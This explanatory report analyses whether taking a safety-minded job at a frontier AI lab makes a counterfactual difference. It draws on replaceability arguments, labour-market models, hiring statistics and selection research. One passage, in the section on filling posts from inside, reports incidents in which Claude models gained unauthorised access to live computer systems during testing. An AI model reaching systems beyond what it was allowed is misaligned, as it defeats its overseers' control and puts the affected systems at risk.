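# Replaceability and the counterfactual impact of a safety-minded hire at a frontier AI lab

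## What counterfactual impact means and where the argument came from

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Some people apply to these labs because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe and hope to make one less likely from the inside. Anyone who takes a job there largely for that reason is a safety-minded hire, whatever their job title. Before accepting, an applicant like this has to ask whether taking the job would change anything, or whether someone similar would otherwise have done much the same work.

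Whether a particular person does good by joining a company can have a different answer from whether the company itself does good. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a writer and researcher on AI risk, explained why he was leaving the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He thought Anthropic was good for the world in expectation, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. But he did not treat the point as decisive, provided that "my working there, in particular, would be net good". He knew people doing safety work inside institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful, and he thought they were right to be there. This kind of judgement compares what happens if a particular person takes the job with what happens if they don't. The literature on that comparison is older than both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it began with discussions of careers in medicine and banking.

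### The surgeon

Direct impact is the value or harm of the work a person does in a post. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if the person takes the job and what happens if they don't. The standard illustration is a surgeon. Jeff Kaufman (2012), in *Replaceability*, imagined one who performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70, saving about 4,000 lives. If she tires of the work and retires at 47, the other surgeons work somewhat longer hours until the hospital hires a replacement, and the 2,000 or so patients she would have saved survive anyway.

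Kaufman then allowed for differences in skill. If a surgeon saves 4,400 people and her replacement would have saved 4,000, her counterfactual impact is 400 lives. But people tend to overrate their own abilities, and a surgeon who saves only 3,600 in the same post has a counterfactual impact of minus 400. Kaufman distinguished the good that a person's own choices cause from the good that a person carries out after others have decided on it, as the surgeon does when the hospital has already decided that someone will operate on those patients.

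### Earning to give, and three ways of counting

The argument spread through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. There it supported earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary. If another able applicant would otherwise do the same work, taking a charity job does less good than it appears to, and taking a lucrative job in a disreputable industry does less harm. The donations still count in full, because whoever else took the lucrative job would probably not have given much away.

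*The replaceability effect*, an early post by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within the movement, supposed that investment banking does harm and asked whether it follows that becoming a banker is bad. The philosopher William MacAskill brought the reasoning into an academic journal with *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagined a graduate, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week as a charity worker. Her replacement would be slightly less efficient and save nine, so Sophie makes a difference of one life a week. He added in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex, but set the complications aside because they did not affect his basic philosophical point.

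In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Benjamin Todd (2012) called comparing a hire with a single replacement the "Simple Analysis". He criticised it for overlooking the "Iteration Effect", in which the person who fills a post usually leaves another one open, so replacements come in chains. These chains affect the estimate of the hire's impact. Todd wrote the thesis in the early days of 80,000 Hours, which he helped to found.

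There are three ways to count the surgeon's impact. The first counts only the lives she saves, which gives 4,000. The second subtracts the lives a single replacement would have saved, which gives 400, or minus 400 if the replacement would have saved more. The third compares the whole world with and without her choice, including what the displaced surgeon does instead, what she would have done in another career, and how other people's behavior changes as a result. Only the third gives counterfactual impact in the full sense. It also fits the definition in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), which is the difference in outcomes between taking a job and not taking it.

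The other two methods are approximations. Counting only what she does gives the right answer if the post would otherwise have stayed empty and she had nothing else worth doing. Subtracting what one replacement would have done in the post gives the wrong answer whenever the displaced candidate would do something valuable elsewhere. If that candidate moves to a town that had no surgeon, the calculation should also include the patients there.

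### Kuhn's objection and Todd's retraction

Ben Kuhn, who wrote from experience in software and finance, thought that people relied on the argument far too heavily. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, he objected to inferring from "someone else will take the job" that an unethical industry has the same effect on the world whether or not one joins it. He pointed first to threshold hiring, in which a firm hires everyone who clears a quality bar instead of filling a fixed number of posts. His example was the trading firm Jane Street, which by his account was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work. A recruit to such a firm doesn't take a place from anyone else, and a refusal leaves the firm with fewer resources. Kuhn argued that replacement is incomplete even at firms with ordinary demand for labour, to a degree that depends on labour-market elasticities. He also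 argued that hiring is so opaque that outsiders can seldom work out what would have happened otherwise. He still thought counterfactual reasoning sound in principle, but he rejected replaceability as a general answer to people who object to harmful jobs.

A commenter named Paul, evidently the researcher Paul Christiano, replied to the point about opacity. He agreed that many and perhaps most appeals to replaceability made the analysis worse, but he could not see why ignorance should favour the assumption that one more person joining means one more person doing the work. He suggested that when nobody can see how a firm decides, the default should be the simple economic estimate, and people should depart from it only when they understand the firm's decisions well enough to justify doing so. This seems right, because opacity is no more reason to assume that a hire adds a whole worker than to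 assume that the hire adds nothing.

Todd also replied to Kuhn that 80,000 Hours had never said a person's net direct impact in a harmful career is zero, only that counterfactual impact is typically less than it looks. That reply is in tension with his July 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. In it, he admitted that the organisation had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, suggesting that people need only compare themselves with whoever would have taken the job instead, and that direct impact is typically near zero. He also admitted that it had used the idea as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs.

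Todd described two misuses of the argument. Someone considering a harmful job, perhaps in order to donate or build skills, reasons that another person would do the harm anyway and so ignores it. Someone considering a job at a high-impact nonprofit reasons that another person would do the good anyway and decides that the job would achieve little. Both treat their impact as negligible, but the argument supports only the conclusion that it is less than it appears. A large benefit or harm is still large if the true impact is half of what it seems.

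There is also little reason to assume that the true figure is tiny. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary. The top candidate may be much better than the next one, and whoever is turned down can do useful work elsewhere. Todd added that most non-consequentialist moral theories condemn doing harm even when someone else is ready to do it. He advised candidates to ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them, or else to focus on more reliable considerations such as personal fit and the importance of the organisation's work.

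Todd ended the post with an apology. He feared that the argument had discouraged some readers too much from taking jobs at high-impact organisations (including 80,000 Hours itself), and that he and his colleagues had been slow to correct the error after they noticed it. He retracted only part of the argument. He kept the distinction between direct and true impact, as well as the argument for earning to give, though he now rated it as relatively weak. Five years later, in 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, he guessed that replaceability might cut a person's impact by about half, a small correction compared with the other uncertainties in choosing a career.

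### The posts at a frontier lab

The argument has since been applied to AI labs, usually to excuse harmful work. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) describes the claim that slightly harmful work at these companies makes no real difference, because so many people apply that someone else would have done it. The guide considers this argument not very strong and says replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. That may dismiss replaceability too quickly, because a lab's jobs vary widely and who the next candidate is may matter much more in some than in others.

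Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave as intended and to understand their inner workings. Safeguards and evaluation staff test models for dangerous capabilities and design the rules under which a lab releases them. Security staff mainly work to stop thieves from copying the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Policy staff study how governments and companies should govern AI, and argue for particular measures. General engineering and product work covers nearly everything else, from training larger models to sales and recruitment. 80,000 Hours estimates that the vast majority of jobs at these companies serve mainly to make the company succeed and to speed up AI. Capabilities work usually means work that mainly makes AI systems more powerful or brings them sooner. The line between safety and capabilities work is blurry. For example, reinforcement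 learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came out of efforts to control models and has arguably accelerated the whole field.

### Comparing the two worlds

In the 2020 interview, Todd used a ratio, counterfactual impact divided by apparent impact. A doctor who seems to save a hundred lives but really adds ten has a "replaceability factor" of 10%. Todd conceded that the scale is confusing, since a totally replaceable person scores zero. The ratio also works poorly for Kaufman's weaker surgeon, whose direct impact is large and positive but whose counterfactual impact is negative, and for lab posts whose direct impact may itself be negative, so a difference is safer. The formula below is this report's own, built from considerations that Todd and others state in words.

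Let h be the hire, L the post at the lab, and O the hire's outside option, which is the best use of h's time if h does not join. Let r be the next candidate, the person the lab would hire if h declined, and let E be the place where r would otherwise work. The fill probability, q, is the chance that the lab would fill the post if h declined. The value of what h does in post L is v(h, L), with harm counted as negative, and likewise for the other pairs.

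If h accepts, h works at the lab and r works at E. The two of them together contribute:

v(h, L) + v(r, E)

If h declines, h takes the outside option. With probability q the lab hires r, who is then no longer at E. With probability 1 − q the post stays empty and r remains at E. The expected contribution of the two is:

v(h, O) + q·v(r, L) + (1 − q)·v(r, E)

Subtract the second line from the first. The term v(r, E) appears in full above and with weight 1 − q below, so q·v(r, E) is left over. Everyone else may also act differently in the two worlds, and S stands for the value of that difference. The result is:

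**impact = v(h, L) − q·v(r, L) + q·v(r, E) − v(h, O) + S**

The first term is the hire's direct impact. The second term, q·v(r, L), is subtracted because it represents work the lab would probably have got anyway. The difference between v(h, L) and v(r, L) depends on a skill gap and a values gap. The skill gap is how much better or worse the hire does the work than the next candidate would. The values gap is how differently the hire would use the discretion of the post because of what he or she cares about.

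The term q·v(r, E) is the hire's credit for freeing the next candidate, r, to do other work. But r may have different aims from the hire. As *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out, someone who takes a post that a similarly suitable person would have filled may mostly be advancing the priorities of the people displaced. The value of r's work at E therefore has to be judged by the hire's own standards, and it may be negative if r does capabilities work at a rival lab.

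Subtracting v(h, O) accounts for what the hire gives up by joining. Carlsmith traced much of his uncertainty about Anthropic to this loss. S covers effects on colleagues, later recruits and rival labs. It also covers any further moves in the displacement chain, the series of job changes that begins when one person takes a post another would have taken. Carlsmith's worry that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the AI safety community's talent belongs partly in S, since another prominent hire may draw others.

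The three ways of counting the surgeon's impact correspond to shorter and longer versions of the formula. Direct impact is v(h, L) alone. The comparison with one replacement keeps only the first two terms and sets q to one. The full version is still a simplification because it allows for only one next candidate and treats the post as either filled or empty. A lab might instead take months to fill the post, which is similar to lowering q. Or it might share the duties among existing staff, as Kaufman's hospital did at first, and S covers that effect.

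Because q multiplies two terms of opposite sign, the effects of being replaceable partly offset each other. If the lab would certainly have hired r, it loses little when h declines, but h's acceptance frees r entirely for other work. If nobody would have filled the post, both terms are zero and the impact is v(h, L) − v(h, O) + S. In the 2020 interview, Todd inferred that a person taking a useful job does some good either way. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, pointed out that if good openings are scarce, the displaced candidate may have nowhere useful to go.

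## Whether the lab would fill the post anyway

The fill probability, q, depends on what limits the lab's size. If the limit is money for researchers, managers to supervise them, or computing power for their experiments, somebody else usually gets a post that an applicant declines. But the post may stay empty if the lab can't find as many good people as it wants.

Economists study the same problem by asking how employment changes when one more person becomes willing to do a job. The headcount effect is the expected number of extra people employed as a result. If h declined and the lab would hire someone else from outside with probability q, then h's acceptance increases its staff by 1 − q on average. For example, if q is 0.75, the headcount effect is 0.25.

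### One more willing worker

In the textbook model, pay in an industry adjusts until the number of people willing to work there equals the number employers want. When pay falls by 1%, employers expand their staff by a percentage called the elasticity of labour demand, e_d, and the number of willing workers shrinks by a percentage called the elasticity of labour supply, e_s.

Suppose an industry employs N people and one more person becomes willing to work in it. At the old rate of pay there is now one worker too many, so pay falls by some small fraction, x. Employers respond by creating e_d·x·N jobs. At the same time, e_s·x·N of the people who were willing to work at the old rate go elsewhere. Pay stops falling when the new jobs equal the newcomer minus the people who have gone:

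e_d·x·N = 1 − e_s·x·N

Collecting the terms gives x·N = 1 / (e_d + e_s). The rise in employment is e_d times that amount, so:

**headcount effect = e_d / (e_d + e_s)**

The headcount effect depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities. If they are equal, the effect is 0.5, so each newcomer adds half a job on average and pushes half a person out of the industry. If supply is three times as elastic as demand, the effect is e_d / (e_d + 3e_d), or 0.25, and three quarters of a person goes elsewhere. The effect is zero if employers don't respond to pay at all (e_d = 0), and one whole job if workers would stay whatever the pay (e_s = 0).

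O'Keeffe-O'Donovan made this argument with diagrams in the 2014 article on economics and replaceability for 80,000 Hours. MacAskill and Todd had asked him how many extra jobs of a given type are created, on average, when one more person becomes willing to do them. He first addressed the worry that no employer notices a single extra worker. Suppose the newcomer lowers pay from $15.01 to $15.00, and there is an even chance that this leads some employer to hire a person it would otherwise have turned away. The expected gain is then half a job. Most employers will ignore so small a change, but a few will be close to the point of adjusting, and the newcomer may be enough to make one of them do so. If a thousand newcomers would change employment, each has on average a thousandth of their combined effect.

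O'Keeffe-O'Donovan then guessed that the effect would be less than 0.5 for banking and consultancy, because people with transferable skills can easily move to other industries when pay falls. He guessed between 0.5 and 1 for charities, because people who strongly want to do charity work are slower to leave. He thought an earlier estimate of 0.6 looked reasonable for qualified doctors in Britain.

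O'Keeffe-O'Donovan said these were informed guesses. Economists have few estimates of supply and demand for single industries, because they need an outside event that shifts only supply or only demand. The studies he cited also disagree. One put the elasticity of the supply of nurses to an individual hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, while another put it at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 1, chosen only for illustration, the formula gives a headcount effect of between about 0.2 and 0.4 for the first study and about 0.9 for the second. He thought it implausible that a job seeker would find a study of the particular market they were about to enter. His model also treats all workers as equally skilled, so it doesn't address how good the next candidate would be. It measures only headcount, so it misses any extra work an employer could get from its existing staff.

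### Three ways a lab might hire

The formula may not fit how a lab hires. It describes a market that clears, meaning that pay adjusts until everyone who wants the work at the going rate has a job and every employer can fill its posts.

A lab may instead have a fixed headcount. Suppose it approves six posts on a research team and has ten acceptable finalists. If one of the top six declines, the seventh-ranked finalist gets the offer, and the headcount effect is close to zero. The remaining effect comes from delay. If the lab needs four months to bring in the replacement, and researchers typically stay three years, the team loses about a ninth of one person's tenure, which is equivalent to a q of roughly 0.89. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan gave training places for British doctors and barristers as examples of fixed numbers. He noted that the effect is also near zero where employers keep pay above the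 market-clearing level, because more people then want the work than there are places, and one more applicant does not increase the number hired.

In a clearing market the headcount effect lies between zero and one, and it is hard to say whether it would be above or below a half for a safety researcher. Like charity workers, people who want to reduce the risk from AI strongly prefer the work, which makes supply less elastic and the effect larger. But O'Keeffe-O'Donovan also expected demand to be fairly inelastic wherever the main input is skilled people, because employers can't easily substitute anything else for them, and inelastic demand makes the effect smaller.

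Under threshold hiring, an organisation takes everyone who meets its quality bar, so each person who accepts a job adds nearly one to its headcount. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan accepted Kuhn's example of Jane Street and added GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had openly said it struggled to find people who met its criteria. He expected this kind of hiring to be rare for junior posts and more common as people acquire specialised skills.

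A job advertisement rarely shows whether a lab hires everyone who meets its bar or hires to a fixed number. A lab that is always looking for exceptional researchers may take every one it finds, or it may raise the bar whenever it finds too many, which amounts to hiring to a fixed number. The difference shows only when two good candidates turn up at once and the lab has to decide whether to make one offer or two.

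### One lab and the whole industry

An extra willing worker can affect one lab's headcount very differently from the headcount of all labs combined. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan pointed out that in a perfectly competitive market, a single firm can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage and nobody for less. Labor supply to that firm is infinitely elastic, so one more willing worker makes almost no difference to its size.

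If an industry has ten identical labs, and supply and demand are equally elastic, a newcomer raises total employment by 0.5, or 0.05 per lab. The lab that hires the newcomer would almost certainly have found someone else, so its q is about 0.95. But that other person now works at another lab, or takes a job from someone who does, and the chain continues until it reaches a post that would not otherwise exist or a person who leaves the industry. The two endings are equally likely here. Real frontier labs are few and differ from one another, and where a handful of employers have power over pay, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expected the effect to be slightly larger than in the competitive case.

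A hire can also add more people to the lab than to the industry. If a lab hires everyone who meets its standard, a researcher who moves there from a rival adds one person to the lab and nobody to the industry, unless the rival replaces them. A researcher who comes from a safety nonprofit adds one person to the labs but nobody to the field of AI safety. So an applicant who mainly wants one lab to behave more safely needs the figure for that lab, while one who worries about speeding up AI as a whole needs the figure for the industry.

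### What firms do when a worker dies

The market model compares a world with an extra worker to a world without one, but it leaves out how long the adjustment takes. Evidence on that comes from ordinary firms that lost a worker unexpectedly. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used social security records to examine 33,983 deaths of full-time German workers between 1980 and 2007, at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. To exclude deaths an employer could have foreseen, they dropped anyone aged 65 or over and anyone with a hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years. They matched each firm to one of the same size where a worker of the same age, sex and education had not died, and compared how the two firms changed.

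At the first annual count, on average about six months after the death, the affected firms had 0.34 fewer workers than their matches. The gap was 0.12 a year later, and after that Jäger and colleagues could detect none. The firms made 0.40 extra hires by the first count, then 0.23 and 0.08 in the next two years. Some workers at the comparison firms had also left by the first count, so the death had removed 0.87 of a worker, and the firms had already made up about three fifths of that. Normal turnover doesn't explain the rest of the recovery, because even after five years the worker would still have been at the firm in more than half of cases.

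The firms replaced people although doing so was expensive. Using a model of how firms set wages, Jäger and colleagues estimated that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of that worker's annual salary, compared with usually about a month's pay in surveys of hiring and training costs. Replacement may be harder still for rare skills. Lazarus (2022), in *A Model of Worker Deaths and Firm Adjustment*, calculated costs almost three times as high in thin labour markets, where relatively few local workers share the occupation. But that result depends heavily on the model. When the team directly compared coworkers' pay rises in thin and thick markets, the differences were not statistically significant.

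In terms of q, these firms look like employers with a roughly fixed number of posts and a delay in filling them. If they had already been hiring every candidate who met their standard, a death would not have led them to hire more people.

This applies only partly to a frontier lab. The average firm in the study had about 14 employees, and half the firms were manufacturers. The typical worker who died had completed an apprenticeship and spent nine years at the firm. A lab whose candidate declines loses nobody who knows its systems, and it may have other finalists waiting, so it should recover faster. But very few people can lead a team in a young research field, and a lab may search for one for a long time. The study gives good reason to expect that refusing an ordinary engineering post mostly causes delay, but it is weaker evidence about posts for which the lab is always short of candidates.

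### Safety teams in 2026

The labs disclose little about how many people work on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, the Future of Life Institute asked each company roughly how many technical staff it had on teams focused on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but gave no numbers. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported a safety centre with a technical staff of "10+".

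Outside estimates of safety headcount vary enormously. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a rough count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to the summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. But *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, out of 604 worldwide. OpenAI's team can hardly have grown thirteenfold between the two counts, so they must differ in what they include, and the difference between them isn't a growth rate. A small team is also ambiguous evidence about q, because the lab may have decided to pay for only a few safety researchers or may have failed to find more.

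Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) reported that Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, more than double its size months earlier. A company growing that fast does not have a fixed total headcount, but each of its teams may still have one, because a manager can have permission to hire exactly four people this quarter.

Most of the hiring is also not for research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted open roles in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of the listings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year before. OpenAI's 21 chip-design roles were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings, perhaps 50 of them in research. Denain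 and Hutcheson did not report safety roles separately, and they warned that a single listing for a research engineer might produce one hire, ten or none. The difference matters a great deal for q, because a listing for one approved post is a case of fixed headcount, while one that stays up as long as good people keep applying is closer to threshold hiring.

In its guide to jobs at frontier AI companies, last substantially updated in August 2024, 80,000 Hours argued that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent. It added that some safety, security and policy roles can be very hard to fill because they demand great skill, sometimes many years of experience, and a close understanding of both the risks and the technology. If that is right, q is well below one for those roles. But high pay alone is weak evidence of a shortage. A lab may pay well because it can't find enough qualified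 people, or it may pay above the market rate and turn qualified people away. In the second case, another applicant adds nothing to its headcount. A large number of applicants is just as ambiguous unless we know how many of them the lab would have been willing to hire.

Seniority probably separates the two cases better than pay does. The Geek's *ИИ меняет рынок труда*, a Russian-language report on an internal Anthropic study, states that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of the company's new technical hires in a year. Anthropic linked the change to the growth of its business functions and to coding tools that let non-technical staff build software. The percentages don't show how many juniors Anthropic hired or rejected, but a lab that gives them a shrinking share of its technical posts is unlikely to be short of junior applicants. This fits O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's expectation that threshold hiring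 occurs mainly among specialists. A single leadership post, such as OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, fits neither case neatly, since the lab can appoint only one person but may leave the post open until someone meets its standard.

### Filling the post from inside

A lab that can't find the right person outside may already employ someone who could do the work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the company's response to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. According to the post, about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes this as a temporary move during an earlier companywide push on security, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after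 recent cyber incidents* calls it a secondment.

Anthropic went further in November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from the teams that train its models and run them for users. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders, while delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. These numbers are large compared with Olson's estimate of 373 safety staff at four labs, though her count may not have included security engineers.

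The transfers suggest that the size of a lab's safety effort doesn't depend only on outside recruitment. Anthropic's leaders decided that more people should do this work, and they found them within the company. If they would also move one person across whenever an outside candidate declines, then q for the safety post is close to one, even at a company that hires everyone good enough. A refusal would leave the safety team the same size and the product team one person smaller. An applicant who accepts a security job at such a lab would in effect add an engineer to product work. In the formula, the next candidate r is the engineer who would have moved, E is the product team, and a hire who thinks that faster product work does harm should count v(r, E) as negative.

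But a companywide push is poor evidence of what happens when one candidate turns down a job. The August post followed serious incidents, and the November transfers came with a delay in training that presumably left some engineers with less to do. Leaders are also more likely to overrule managers who want to keep their staff when moving 100 people at once than when filling one vacancy. Skills also limit who can move. A good product engineer can probably learn to secure internal systems quickly, but may need years to become a strong researcher on how to make models behave as intended. Some of the people who moved in November came from model training, where the skills are closer to those of safety research, so the lab is less limited in this way than a company without such staff.

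For a junior or general engineering post on a safety or security team, q is probably much closer to one than to a half, because the lab can choose between outside applicants and its own engineers. For an experienced specialist, q could be well below a half, particularly if the lab has been searching for months and has nobody suitable on staff. An applicant can refine the estimate by asking the hiring manager whether the lab would make two offers if it found two equally good candidates, and whether anyone at the lab is doing the work in the meantime.

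## How far the hire surpasses the next candidate

If the lab would fill the post anyway, a hire's effect on its work depends on how he or she compares with the next candidate. The two may have different aims, but if we assume for now that they differ only in how well they do the job, the skill gap between them is v(h, L) − v(r, L). Nobody can observe this gap, because the next candidate never does the work. We can still estimate its average size from how many people apply, how much their skill varies, and how well the lab can tell them apart.

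### The best of a hundred

Suppose 100 people apply for one post and the lab scores them using interviews and tests. Suppose also that the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean. On average, the highest score will be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the second highest 2.15, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations.

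The reasoning behind that figure is short. A value x falls between the top two scores when exactly one applicant scores above it and the other n − 1 score below it. If Φ(x) is the chance that any one applicant scores below x, the probability of this is n·Φ(x)^(n−1)·(1 − Φ(x)). Adding up that probability over all values of x gives the average distance between first and second:

**expected gap = n ∫ Φ(x)^(n−1) · (1 − Φ(x)) dx**

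The gap is 0.54 with 10 applicants and 0.29 with 1,000, so a tenfold rise in applications narrows it, but not by much.

The gap of 0.36 standard deviations is in scores, though, and scores predict performance imperfectly. If the correlation between scores and performance is ρ, a candidate who scores one standard deviation above another will on average perform ρ standard deviations better. With a correlation of 0.4, the expected gap in performance is 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.14 standard deviations.

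Is 0.4 realistic? In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, a large review of hiring research, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that selection methods predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. Earlier estimates were too high because of a statistical correction. If a firm has already used a test to choose its staff, their scores will be similar, and the test will look less useful than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between scores and performance upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested current employees, whom firms had almost never chosen with the test in question, so large adjustments made those tests look too good.

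The follow-up paper *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the revised figures. Structured interviews, which put the same planned questions to every candidate, had the highest average correlation with job performance, at 0.42. Tests of job knowledge reached 0.40 and work samples 0.33, while unstructured interviews reached only 0.19 and years of experience 0.07. Employers usually combine several methods, and combinations of up to five common ones averaged 0.47. A figure of 0.4 is therefore about right for one good method and slightly low for a careful process that combines several.

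| Applicants | Gap in score | Performance gap, unstructured interview (0.19) | Performance gap, structured interview (0.42) | Performance gap, several methods (0.47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Using the older, more favourable estimates would change little. The highest, 0.54 for work samples, gives a performance gap of 0.19 with 100 applicants. These estimates are also averages, and the correlations vary a lot between settings. By Sackett and colleagues' estimates, the correlation for structured interviews would fall below 0.18 in about one setting in ten. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary jobs, and good research in a young field may be harder to predict than good performance in an established occupation.

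### What an offer shows about the runner-up

80,000 Hours rejects the "someone else would do it" excuse partly because a person who gets an offer will probably do the work better than the next candidate, and so do more harm if the work is harmful. But an offer is only weak evidence that the person would do the work better.

With 100 applicants and a correlation of 0.4 between selection score and job performance, the first choice should outperform the runner-up by 0.14 standard deviations on average. But most of the variation in performance comes from factors the score doesn't capture, and the difference between the two candidates on those factors has a standard deviation of about 1.3. The first choice will therefore outperform the runner-up only about 54% of the time. Even with a correlation of 0.7, well above anything in the review, the figure would be roughly 60%. At a correlation of 0.4,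 nearly half of first choices would perform worse than the runner-up, so a negative counterfactual impact, like the minus 400 of Kaufman's surgeon, would not be unusual.

Selection still helps the lab. The first choice should perform about one standard deviation better than the average applicant, and the runner-up about 0.86 standard deviations better. A lab that chooses carefully will usually get someone good, even if its first choice declines. An applicant who reads an offer as proof of being exceptional is comparing themselves with the average applicant rather than the runner-up.

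The comparison is a little more favourable when the lab fills several posts at once. Suppose it takes the top 10 of 100 applicants. If any one of them declines, the eleventh gets an offer. The average member of the top ten scores about 0.48 standard deviations above the eleventh, which corresponds to 0.19 standard deviations in performance if scores and performance have a correlation of 0.4. The strongest of the ten should outperform the eleventh by about 0.5 standard deviations, while the tenth is barely distinguishable from the eleventh. Candidates rarely learn where they ranked, but being recruited by name or having an offer kept open for a year is better evidence of a large gap than an ordinary offer.

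### Where the gap is wider

The bell curve may understate how much researchers differ. Most academics have few citations and a handful have tens of thousands, so research output may have a heavy tail, with far more extreme cases than a bell curve would predict. One way to model this is to apply the bell curve to the natural logarithm of output. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, a researcher one standard deviation above the median produces about 2.7 times as much as the median researcher.

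In that case, a gap of 0.14 means the first choice produces about 15% more than the runner-up. Their expected outputs are about 2.5 and 2.2 times the average applicant's, so the difference is about a third of an average applicant's output. If the lab could predict performance perfectly, the first choice would typically produce 43% more than the runner-up.

Some heavy tails are more extreme. Suppose that each time we double the level of output, only a quarter as many people exceed it. Then the best person produces on average twice as much as the second best, however many people apply, although in half of all cases the ratio is below about 1.4. In that case, even a very popular employer can lose a lot if its best candidate goes elsewhere. But much of this advantage disappears if the lab can't reliably identify the best candidate. So heavy tails matter most where a track record shows ability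 before the lab hires. A researcher who has already started a productive line of work is easier to judge than someone who has only done well in interviews.

A thin pool also widens the gap, as the table shows. With five applicants and a correlation of 0.42, the expected difference is 0.28 standard deviations, nearly twice the difference with 100. A short list doesn't make the pool thin, though. If a lab narrows 100 applicants down to ten finalists and does it well, the top two finalists are the top two of the 100, and the gap in their scores is still 0.36 standard deviations. The pool is thin only if few people could do the job, or few of those who could are willing to take it.

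### Scarce applicants and scarce leaders

A leadership post can have very few candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the world's roughly 600 technical safety staff could lead a research team at a frontier lab, and that one in ten of those would consider moving in a given year. A lab looking for a team leader would then have about six candidates worldwide, even if thousands of people apply for its junior posts. With six candidates, the expected gap between the hire and the next candidate is 0.63 in score and about 0.25 in performance.

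The same field can therefore have too many people at one level and too few at another. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, can turn away many able people while labs still struggle to find research leads. These programmes can grow only as fast as they find mentors, and potential mentors are often the same people who could lead a team. So a low acceptance rate is evidence that places for beginners are scarce, perhaps because leaders are scarce, but it does not show that the next candidate for a senior post would be nearly as good as the first.

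Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how responsibility grows with experience at the company. New employees carry out tasks someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. Later they receive a goal and work out their own approach, and the most senior employees decide which problems are worth working on. A shortage of these senior employees takes years to relieve, because people acquire the skill by working their way up, and a company can't speed that up much by paying more.

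Anthropic appears to look for this skill earlier now. The company's internal study found that juniors made up a falling share of new technical hires, and that independence and the ability to make decisions counted for more in hiring. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that juniors also fell from 21% to 14% of existing technical staff. The study drew on personnel data, surveys, internal messages and 17 interviews. It can't show that AI caused the change, because the company was growing fast and reorganising at the same time. But the change is consistent with a lab that has enough people to carry out instructions and wants more who can decide what the instructions should be.

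Engineers and managers may also be more interchangeable than they were. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that Anthropic's managers were making twice as many code changes as before, because AI tools let them contribute to software directly. A manager can therefore do some of the work of a missing engineer, but engineers can't as easily supply a research agenda when a team lacks a research lead.

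### AI systems as substitutes for the hire

The alternative to a hire can now be AI agents instead of another person. If the rest of the team could use agents to do work worth A while the post stayed empty, then (1 − q)·A should be subtracted from S, the term for changes in what other people do. Even if nobody else would have filled the post, agents may have been able to do much of the researcher's job.

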